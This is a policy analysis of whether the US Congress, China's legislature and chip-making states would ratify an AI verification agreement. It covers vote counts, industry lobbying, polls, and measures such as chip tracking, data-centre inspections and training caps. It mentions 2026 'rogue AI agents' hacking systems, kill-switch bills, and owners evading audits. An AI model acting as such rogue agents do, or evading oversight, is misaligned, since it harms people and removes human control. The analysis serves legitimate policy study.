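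The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress can leave a treaty unratified indefinitely. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, on the same day as the United States, and by 2000 its government was saying that it had sent the treaty to the legislature. The Standing Committee has neither ratified nor rejected it. The usual explanation is that China's leaders are waiting for the United States to ratify. China says it has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996, and it has let the treaty's organisation certify several monitoring stations on its territory. The Standing Committee very rarely votes down even domestic bills. One exception was a change to the highway law, which fell one vote short in 1999 and passed six months later.

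Because the Communist Party controls the committee's agenda, a Chinese leader who wants an agreement can count on ratification, and foreign partners have little reason to fear what Putnam calls involuntary defection. Beijing can also delay ratification until the US Senate has voted, so that China is not bound alone. But Chinese negotiators lose a bargaining tool, because they cannot plausibly refuse a demand by saying that their legislature would reject it.

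It is less clear whether China's promises are harder to believe. Chinese legislators won't hold hostile hearings, demand public reports on compliance or fight a decision to withdraw, but American legislators didn't stop the withdrawals from the Iran deal and the INF Treaty either. The larger drawback is that China's silence on ratification is hard to interpret. After the Senate rejected the Test Ban Treaty, supporters knew who had voted no and why, whereas nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what would persuade the Standing Committee to ratify it, or whether anyone is opposed.

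A ratification vote in Beijing is weak evidence of what will happen in a Chinese data centre. Orders to companies and local officials would be better evidence, though these can also fail. During an air pollution campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city made rich by a large AI developer would have similar reasons to protect it.

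### Britain and the chip-making states

The United States and China could not track the world's AI chips without help from the places that design and make chips and chip-making machines. A treaty would have to go through a different approval procedure in each.

| Place | Part in the chip supply | Who approves a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Arm's processor designs | The government, after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can object, but no vote is required. |
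| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing chips | Both houses of parliament. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless a fifth of either house asks for explicit approval. |
| Japan | Chip-making machines and materials | The Diet. The lower house prevails if the upper house rejects the treaty or does not act within 30 days. |
| South Korea | Memory for AI chips, from SK Hynix and Samsung | The National Assembly, by simple majority, if the treaty limits sovereignty, costs significant money or needs new laws |
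| Taiwan | TSMC's chip factories | The Legislative Yuan, by simple majority |

None of these legislatures normally needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, although the Dutch constitution requires one for a treaty that conflicts with it. In Britain, the House of Commons can block ratification by repeating its objection every 21 sitting days, but it has never done so. British legislators have more influence over the laws that let inspectors in, such as the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. If the Manchester Compact turns out to be a political commitment, the government would not have to lay it before Parliament.

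The Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's advanced machines in 2023 by ministerial regulation, without a vote in parliament, so it could also attach reporting duties to export licences fairly easily. The European Union might have to conclude an agreement that covered trade or personal data, and the European Parliament would then have to consent, as it did for the SWIFT agreement. If national parliaments also had to approve it, the agreement would have to wait for the slowest of them. The EU's members signed their Additional Protocols in September 1998, but the protocols took effect together only in April 2004.

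Japan brought its Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force a year after signing it. South Korea took almost five years, and then told the IAEA within months that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. The protocol's broader reporting requirements probably brought the experiment to light.

Taiwan is the hardest case. China claims it as a province and would object to its joining an AI agreement as a state. Taiwan has no seat at the IAEA, but the agency has inspected its reactors for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, and an AI agreement could use a similar one. Taiwanese legislators would still be wary of anything that gave Beijing access to the chipmaker TSMC. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, and the agreement never passed. Legislators could instead approve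 an arrangement in which TSMC reports its chip sales to American officials or an international body, without letting anyone from China into a factory.

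## Which interests would move votes on an AI agreement

In 1997 the main American chemical industry association lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would send foreign inspectors into its members' plants. In 2001, objections from the drug industry helped to end negotiations on similar inspections for biological weapons. AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies would also bear the burden of inspections, and they know more than most legislators about what an inspector could learn.

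### Why chemical companies helped and drug companies did not

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of America's basic industrial chemicals, had advised the American negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention since the 1980s. Some members had also opened their plants for trial inspections. The industry had therefore helped to write the rules that protect its trade secrets, and it knew roughly how much an inspection would disrupt a plant.

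The companies also stood to lose money if the United States stayed out. Three years after the convention took effect, its members had to stop trading some weapons-related chemicals with countries that had not joined. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. Inspections cost large companies little by comparison.

Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued that inspections would burden thousands of small firms, but supporters could answer that the chemical industry's main association wanted the convention. In April 1997, 29 of the 55 Republican senators voted for it, along with all 45 Democrats. The industry had supported the convention just as firmly in September 1996, but Clinton's officials gave up on a planned vote that month after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against it. By the following April,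 Dole had lost the election, senators had negotiated 28 conditions, and Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, had decided to vote yes. Industry support made it easier for Republicans to vote yes, but it was not enough without their leaders' support.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants and accept some routine visits to them. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the trade association of the large drug companies, opposed routine visits. It would accept only investigations of a specific suspicion, and only after a vote of the member states.

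A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it. An inspector could carry a strain away on a swab, and a rival could then grow its own supply. A rival would learn much less about cheap production from a sample of an ordinary industrial chemical. The drug companies also had little to lose if the talks failed, because no country was threatening to stop buying their medicines.

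By 2001, negotiators had weakened the draft protocol so much that the host would decide how much visitors saw on a routine visit. In July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, so the Senate never had a text to vote on. He said it would put national security and "confidential business information" at risk. The George W. Bush administration also thought the protocol would not catch cheats. The government had secrets of its own, too. *The New York Times* revealed that September that it had been running classified research on defence against germ weapons. The drug industry was therefore only one cause of the failure, though it had already persuaded the Clinton administration to resist the stronger checks that might have made the protocol worth having.

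Like the drug companies, AI developers have secrets to protect. A rival who obtained a model's weights could run the model without repeating the work of training it. Developers also lose nothing today if governments fail to agree on checks. But a count of chips would reveal no more than many chemical inspections do, so developers could tolerate it and still fight any check that risked exposing the weights.

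### Democrats who want talks, and what they ask for

The clearest support in Congress for verification is a letter that 17 Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, sent to President Trump on 23 September 2026, the day before he was due to meet Xi Jinping. They asked for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. They also wanted "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. That phrase could cover anything from satellite images to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and cited the verified nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a model, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

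House Democrats asked for less in a letter to the secretary of state and the Treasury secretary on 18 September, signed by 29 of them, including one delegate who cannot vote on the House floor. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they wanted shared safety standards, a crisis channel, efforts to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and meetings between American and Chinese researchers, but did not list verification among their aims. The following week, Trump and Xi agreed on an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the House Democrats got the aim that required the least from Congress.

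Other Democrats have pressed for diplomacy in general terms. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a letter urging Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). After the November elections, James Walkinshaw of Virginia argued that China, like the United States, does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems (Robles and DiMolfetta 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wanted the September talks to cover slowing the pace of AI development but warned against expecting a treaty from them.

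The most restrictive proposal is a bill from Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

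The Sanders-Casar bill would also create the domestic offence needed for a challenge inspection at an unwilling company. But it is unclear how much support the bill would attract, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A total ban is also open to the objection that small violations could go undetected, which helped defeat the Comprehensive Test Ban.

### Where the parties agree: staying ahead of China

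Not all Democrats want limits. In November 2025, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution declaring American dominance in AI vital to the country's security and prosperity. Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Jeanne Shaheen and Republicans Dave McCormick and Roger Wicker co-sponsored it. The senators also called for continued efforts to keep advanced chips from China (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025).

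The resolution's sponsors estimated that the United States had between 43 and 120 times as much computing power as China. If that is even roughly right, an equal cap on both countries would require the United States to give up much more than China. To support such a cap, senators who see the lead as the main source of safety would have to believe that the danger from AI itself outweighed the loss, and better inspections in China would not convince them of that.

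Coons may soon matter more than the other signatories. Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, did not run again in 2026, and Coons was next in seniority. If Coons becomes chair, a senator who helped write the dominance resolution will decide whether the committee takes up an AI treaty. Van Hollen also sits on the committee, so its Democrats would be divided.

Bills to track and restrict AI chips have the broadest support. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report any that had been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, agreed to add Cotton's bill to the annual defence bill.

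The defence package also included a bill by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, with the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim and the Republican James Risch. It would press the Netherlands and other allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to adversaries, and apply US export rules to their companies if they refused. *The Washington Sun* reported that on 3 December Congress was still weighing the chip controls and Republicans were seeking Trump's approval.

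Location tracking is a form of compute verification. Cotton organised the 2015 letter warning Iran's leaders that a later president could revoke the nuclear deal, so Cotton's bill is unlikely to be intended as a step towards arms control. But the bill would give the American government a tool that an agreement could later use. Legislators who would reject a promise to China may vote for the same technology as a way to police China.

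Some Democrats want both an agreement and tighter chip controls. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts signed Van Hollen's letter and, on the same day, joined Schumer at a news conference to demand chip restrictions. The two aims could conflict in a negotiation, because China has objected to these and similar bills and would probably ask for relief from chip controls in return for admitting inspectors. Warren and Schumer have accused Trump of making that concession too readily.

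### The missing Republicans

No Republican signed either the Van Hollen letter or the House Democrats' letter, and no Republican in Congress appears to have publicly backed a verified AI agreement with China. Several Republicans have taken positions that leave some room for such an agreement.

In a May 2026 letter to the administration, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called a "grand bargain" with China naive, arguing that China has a record of breaking its promises and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. But he accepted talks on any policy that the United States would want to adopt alone for its own security, "even if we knew the PRC may cheat" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026).

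An agreement on reporting accidents or protecting model weights from theft would pass Banks's test, since both would help the United States whatever China did. A cap on training would fail it, because the United States would gain mainly if China kept to the cap too, and that would need verification. The agreements that pass the test are therefore the ones that need verification least. Banks did, however, ask officials which incidents companies should have to report, and a law on that subject would make the incident channel with China more useful.

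Josh Hawley of Missouri is the Republican senator most willing to regulate AI companies. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models, which would give the government some of the expertise that model verification requires. Yet in January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025). Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) also lists limits on AI collaboration with China among his proposals. Depending on its wording, such a law could stop American and Chinese engineers from examining each other's monitoring devices.

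Most of the other Republicans at Hawley's September hearing on rogue AI agents talked about competition. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must not fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Steve Daines of Montana praised Trump's meeting with Xi but insisted that the United States keep its lead (IANS, *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). In November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support cheap American models to counter Chinese ones (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

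Republicans have been readier to work with Democrats on domestic rules. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026) describes a bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a broader bill on advanced AI. Both pairs were building support after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's survival. A Republican who votes for domestic testing and reporting rules has accepted much of the law that an agreement would need, but could still oppose the agreement itself.

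Trump's position is harder to determine. In mid-September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By the end of the month, he had agreed to the safety channel with Xi and persuaded AI executives to sign a safety commitment that he called "morally binding". Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him on AI, so if he changed his mind, many of them could follow.

### What the companies want

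The leading AI developers have asked for some rules. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

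In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law covering the most advanced AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

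Much of this plan overlaps with what an international agreement would require at home. If a statute already placed outside evaluators inside American laboratories, Congress would have less new law to write when it approved a treaty. The chemical companies had prepared in a similar way with their trial inspections. The developers also have a commercial reason to want an agreement, because a domestic slowdown would hold back only American companies, and slowing their Chinese competitors would require an agreement with China.

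David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, for example by asking for rules that large companies can afford and small rivals cannot. The charge has some merit, because testing and risk assessments cost small developers proportionally more. But a waiting period would mainly burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so a company that wanted only to protect its position probably would not have proposed it.

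The accusation, even if unfair, may hurt an agreement. Senators in 1997 could treat the chemical industry's support as proof that inspections were bearable, whereas an adviser to the president in 2026 treated the AI industry's support as a reason for suspicion. Republicans who distrust the large technology companies could adopt the adviser's argument, so an endorsement from Anthropic or OpenAI might win fewer votes than the chemical companies' endorsement did.

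The companies are also less united than their leaders' statements suggest. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September asking them to keep Cotton's location-tracking bill out of the defence bill. Roll Call noted that Anthropic was the exception among the big AI companies. Altman and Hassabis also supported a slowdown in September, and location tracking is a basic tool for checking one.

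Nvidia and other chip makers have the most to lose from a cap on training, since it could reduce demand for their best products. They also worry that foreign buyers will avoid chips that report to Washington. The council argued that merely "creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does damage. This is partly an objection to one-sided tracking, and buyers would have less reason to switch if an agreement put the same checks on China's chips. The technology is probably not the obstacle, because Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips by the end of 2025.

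An agreement could also open the Chinese market further to chip makers if verified limits led Washington to relax its export controls. Nvidia reported that sales of its H200 chip in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It might support a deal that let it sell more there, and many of the senators who distrust the company would oppose the deal for the same reason.

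Cloud companies have different interests from chip makers. In November 2025 Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business backed a bill by Banks that would have made chip makers serve American customers before Chinese ones, while Nvidia opposed it. A cap on the largest training runs would hurt cloud companies less than chip makers, because they could still rent out chips to run existing models. Inspections would hurt them more, because inspectors would be in their buildings and foreign customers might move their files elsewhere if they thought Chinese or American officials could read them. Cloud companies would probably press Congress hardest on customers' data and on who pays when an inspection interrupts service.

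### What the polls can and cannot tell a senator

American polls show wide support for restraint, though the answers depend on the question. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent said developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns against unsafe AI and so has a stake in the result, but other pollsters have found similar attitudes.

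Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent chose the rules, and 9 per cent preferred faster development. In the same survey, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Both Van Hollen and Cotton could therefore claim majority public support.

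The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closest to asking about an agreement. In 2024 it surveyed about 3,600 registered voters after giving them a briefing and arguments on both sides. More than seven in ten, including a majority of Republicans, wanted the United States to help create an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Because of the briefing, these answers are better evidence than quick reactions to an unfamiliar idea. But it is easier to support creating an agency than to support letting its inspectors, some of them Chinese, enter a data centre in Virginia.

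All three surveys also came before the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, which have probably raised public concern. But senators have ignored polls showing stronger support than these. In June 1999 a survey by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm found that 82 per cent of voters wanted the Senate to approve the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Four months later, 51 of the 55 Republican senators voted against it. Few voters choose a senator because of a treaty vote, but organised opponents of a treaty remember how senators voted.

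### The numbers from January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, counting two independents who sit with them, and Republicans 44. NBC News estimated that Democrats would finish with 259 House seats to the Republicans' 176, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. If every Democrat voted yes, 11 Republicans would have to join them, and each Democrat who voted no would raise that number by one. For example, if Coons and Klobuchar opposed a treaty that gave up the American lead in AI, it would need 13 Republicans.

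The table compares the 11 votes with the number of Republicans who supported earlier treaties that a Democratic president wanted.

| Treaty | Republican senators in favour | Share of all Republican senators |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 53% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 4 of 55 | 7% |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 | 31% |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 8 of 47 | 17% |
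| AI treaty, 2027 or 2028, if all Democrats agree | 11 of 44 needed | 25% |

Winning a quarter of the Republicans would be within the range of past votes, but most of the senators who cast those votes have left. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, only Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska were still in the Senate in 2026.

Until January 2029, however, a treaty can reach the Senate only if Trump sends it there, and the Democratic majority cannot make a president negotiate one. If Trump did submit an AI treaty, many Republicans would probably follow him and the doubtful votes would be Democratic, the reverse of the usual problem. The treaty would need 23 Democrats if all 44 Republicans voted for it, and 45 if only half of the Republicans did.

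The 17 senators who signed Van Hollen's letter would be the natural first members of that group, but they might not like Trump's terms. Schumer has accused Trump of negotiating away export controls, and Ron Wyden of Oregon has accused him of "giving away the store to China". A treaty that exchanged American chips for inspections in China could lose the votes of some of the Democrats who asked for verification.

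The law to admit inspectors would be easier to pass than the treaty. If the Democrats stayed united, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate, and no Republicans in the House. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. Congress could use the same ordinary majorities to pass a domestic law on testing, incident reports or chip tracking before any agreement exists. That would suit the Republicans who want those rules but not a deal with China.

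## Which AI verification schemes could pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any treaty will still need Republican votes in the Senate. The table gives estimates of how likely that Congress would be to pass each measure before its term ends in January 2029, if President Trump had agreed the measure with China and asked for the votes. "Likely" means a chance above about two in three, "unlikely" means a chance below about one in five, and "uncertain" means anything in between. The grades are judgements based on the historical record, not calculations. Trump may never ask for the stricter measures, so their actual chances are lower than the grades imply.

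The grades cover only the US Congress because it is the hardest legislature to win over. The other chip-making states normally need at most a simple majority, and China's Standing Committee would follow the leadership.

| Measure | What Congress would have to do | Closest precedent | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Make companies report incidents | Cyberattack reporting law, 2022 | Likely |
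| Satellite and power monitoring | Nothing for satellites; a reporting duty for utilities | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Likely |
| Location checks on exported chips | Pass the annual defence bill with the chip measures in it | Export licensing | Likely |
| Register of chips at home, shared with China | Make owners report, and approve the exchange | START I data exchange, 1992 | Uncertain |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Make developers report | Missile-launch notices, 1988 | Uncertain |
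| Data-centre inspections | Approve the agreement and pass an inspection law | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997–98 | Uncertain |
| Sensors beside chips | Let the government order and pay for installation | INF factory-gate checks, 1988 | Uncertain |
| Chips that others can switch off | Order chip makers to build in the function | None | Unlikely |
| Model tests by each state's own agency | Set up compulsory testing and allow the exchange of results | Shared drug-plant inspections, 2012 | Uncertain |
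| Workload checks by foreign verifiers | Make operators keep logs, and let verifiers use them | EU agreement on SWIFT data, 2010 | Unlikely |
| Cap on training | Approve a treaty or pass an act, plus a domestic ban | Threshold Test Ban, 1990 | Unlikely |
| Halt to advanced development | The same, plus limits on research | Comprehensive Test Ban, rejected 1999 | Unlikely |

### Easy to count, hard to separate from business

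A verification scheme is less likely to pass if it checks what chips are used for than if it only counts them. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers an explanation. It classifies weapons technology by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). If observers can't tell the uses apart from a distance, they have to inspect more closely, and when the technology is widely used, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

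Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Four of them show how the two properties combine.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Is it in wide use? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes | No | Limits, checked by satellite and later by inspectors |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits in 1922 and 1930, with no inspections |
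| Nuclear material | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons | No | Yes | Nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row the "dead zone". In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspectors might have been able to tell them apart, but the administration thought inspections would put military and civilian secrets at unacceptable risk. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept. When West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would spy through the IAEA, their concern was limited to their nuclear industry, since an inspector in a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's forces.

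AI software belongs in the dead zone. A model is a file that anyone can copy, and an army may use the same model to find targets that a bank uses to find bugs. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates civilian and military AI as inseparable, whereas some steps in making nuclear weapons are at least partly observable. Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

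Chips are a more hopeful case. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology in ease of verification. A cluster needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of power, and cooling, so an inspector can find it and count its chips. But unlike a missile silo, one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence analysts at once.

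Inspecting data centres sets legislators who want closer checks on China against those who want to protect American companies and the Pentagon. Missile inspections could satisfy the first group with little harm to the interests of the second. With data centres, a concession to one group is more likely to lose the other, so fewer agreements could be ratified. Chemical inspections raised a similar problem for industry, but by 1997 the American armed forces had given up chemical weapons and had little to lose, whereas they are using more AI every year.

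Daley describes a loop that can arise when fear of spying limits what inspectors see. The limits leave doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The two sides gave up on banning underground tests, the kind that needed inspections, and the Senate approved a partial ban by 80 votes to 19. An AI agreement could invite similar bargaining over what size of hidden training run the checks must catch. Daley expects some senators to propose technical requirements that are really meant to kill the agreement.

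Vaynman and Volpe suggest that domestic politics matters more when the technology poses fewer obstacles to an agreement. SALT II, for example, failed even though it covered missiles, the easiest case. If they are right, whether chip counts pass would depend on Congress's attitude to China, while workload checks could fail even if senators wanted an agreement.

Their prediction may also be too gloomy about data centres. Harack and colleagues made pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concluded that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years, if they built the equipment and a shared data centre. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. States may therefore be able to limit large training runs long before they can limit military uses of the resulting models.

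### Notices, satellites and chip locations

Washington and Beijing already have a channel for AI incidents, so Congress would only have to make sure officials had information to send through it. In 2022 Congress passed a law, as part of a spending bill, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. A similar law for AI incidents would need the same ordinary majorities. Opponents would probably say that companies would be revealing weaknesses China could exploit, but the reports would go to the American government, which would choose what to pass on. The measure would also pass Senator Banks's test, because it would be useful even if China cheated. The larger risk is delay, since officials had still not finished the regulations needed to enforce the 2022 law three years after it passed.

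Satellites need even less from Congress, which pays for them with or without an agreement. The two governments would mainly have to promise not to hide data centres or interfere with each other's satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar promises in 1972. Power use partly answers the usual objection that satellites see too little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them needs transmission lines that are visible from space. Inspectors could visit factories that use that much power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they had not become data centres.

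Power records are less sensitive than most intelligence, and American utilities already report sales and capacity to federal statisticians. Congress could extend those reports with little opposition. But a measure that requires so little of Americans will reassure few senators about China.

Congress was close to passing a form of compute verification at the start of December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, the first time he had signalled support for them, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

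One of the bills, Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, deals with chip locations and would also accept inventory checks on chips sent abroad. Its main opponent on technical grounds was the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which can support American government audits.

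The bill would provide weak verification. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits" as one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. Random or short-notice visits would fix this.

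The bill also leaves out chips inside the United States, so it puts no new duty on American data centres, which helps explain its popularity. An agreement with China would have to cover those chips too. Congress could make owners report them, as it made chemical companies report their activities in 1998. Opponents would say that sharing a list of data centres with Beijing would show it what to target. Supporters could answer that the largest sites are already visible from space, and that START I came with an exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for long-range nuclear weapons. That answer is weaker for small sites, which rivals may not know about.

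Another measure in the same package could make a deal harder to reach. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If both bills pass, American officials will be better able to track chips but will have less freedom to offer them to China in return for inspections.

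### Inside the data centre

Congress would have to approve the agreement and pass a law like the chemical weapons act of 1998, one that provides for warrants, penalties and funding, to let foreign inspectors into American data centres. Opponents would object most to having Chinese officials inside leading American AI companies. Supporters could reply that inspectors would see the machines but not the work on them, and that Americans would get the same access in China.

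The MIRI draft cites inspections that American companies already accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are present. Those inspectors are Americans enforcing American law, so the examples show only that businesses can tolerate constant inspection. The INF Treaty is a better guide to what senators will accept from foreigners. It allowed Soviet inspectors to stay beside a missile plant in Utah for 13 years and check the vehicles leaving it, but not to go inside.

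Similar checks at the gate of a data centre would work for counting chips, which arrive and leave by truck, but would reveal nothing about trained models, which leave by cable. An inspection law limited to counting chips could pass. One that also let inspectors examine the computers would probably lose the cloud companies' support, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had only seven votes to spare even with the chemical industry's support.

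Sensors beside the chips could fill part of the gap by measuring power use and network traffic. The IAEA already relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The most likely objection is that a foreign-designed device could be used for spying. To address this, both sides could examine the design and choose a device that only takes readings. Even if that reassured senators, they would be voting for equipment that few people have tested.

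Verification functions built into chips would be harder to get approved. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to make such functions secure against a capable state, so they could not be ready much before the next Congress ends. The draft also allows for chips that an international council could disable remotely. The United States and China would each have a seat and a veto on the council, so China could not lawfully switch off American chips on its own. But senators would ask whether Chinese hackers could do it, and engineers could not rule that out.

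Foreign checks on workloads have the weakest prospects of any measure short of a cap. The European Parliament let an ally search bank-transfer data only after an initial refusal and new safeguards, whereas Congress would be opening companies' computing records to a rival. Daley warns that even harmless-looking records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and that a rival could store the records and study them later with better AI. The answer to this objection is the shared data centre and cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose, but nobody has built such a centre. Until somebody does, Congress could more easily fund its development than approve the checks. Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification methods could prompt agreements, which would be a good reason to fund the work early.

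Model testing has a better chance of passing if each state's own agency does it. Congress would need to pass a testing law, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have already introduced a bill. The American and Chinese governments could then exchange results. In 2012 Congress let American drug regulators rely on foreign regulators' inspections of drug plants, and they now do so for European Union countries. But those regulators chose partners they trusted. An American senator would have little reason to believe a Chinese test report, and could support testing at home while dismissing the exchange as worthless.

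### Warnings and caps

A cap on AI training is no more likely to pass than the workload checks needed to enforce it. If the cap covered military work, it would probably also need a treaty or an act of Congress under the US Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961.

The Senate has approved numerical limits before, including the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the 1922 limits on warships, which passed 74 to 1. The 1922 treaty made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large ships. It needed no inspectors because a battleship is hard to disguise, whereas a training run is much easier to disguise as ordinary computing.

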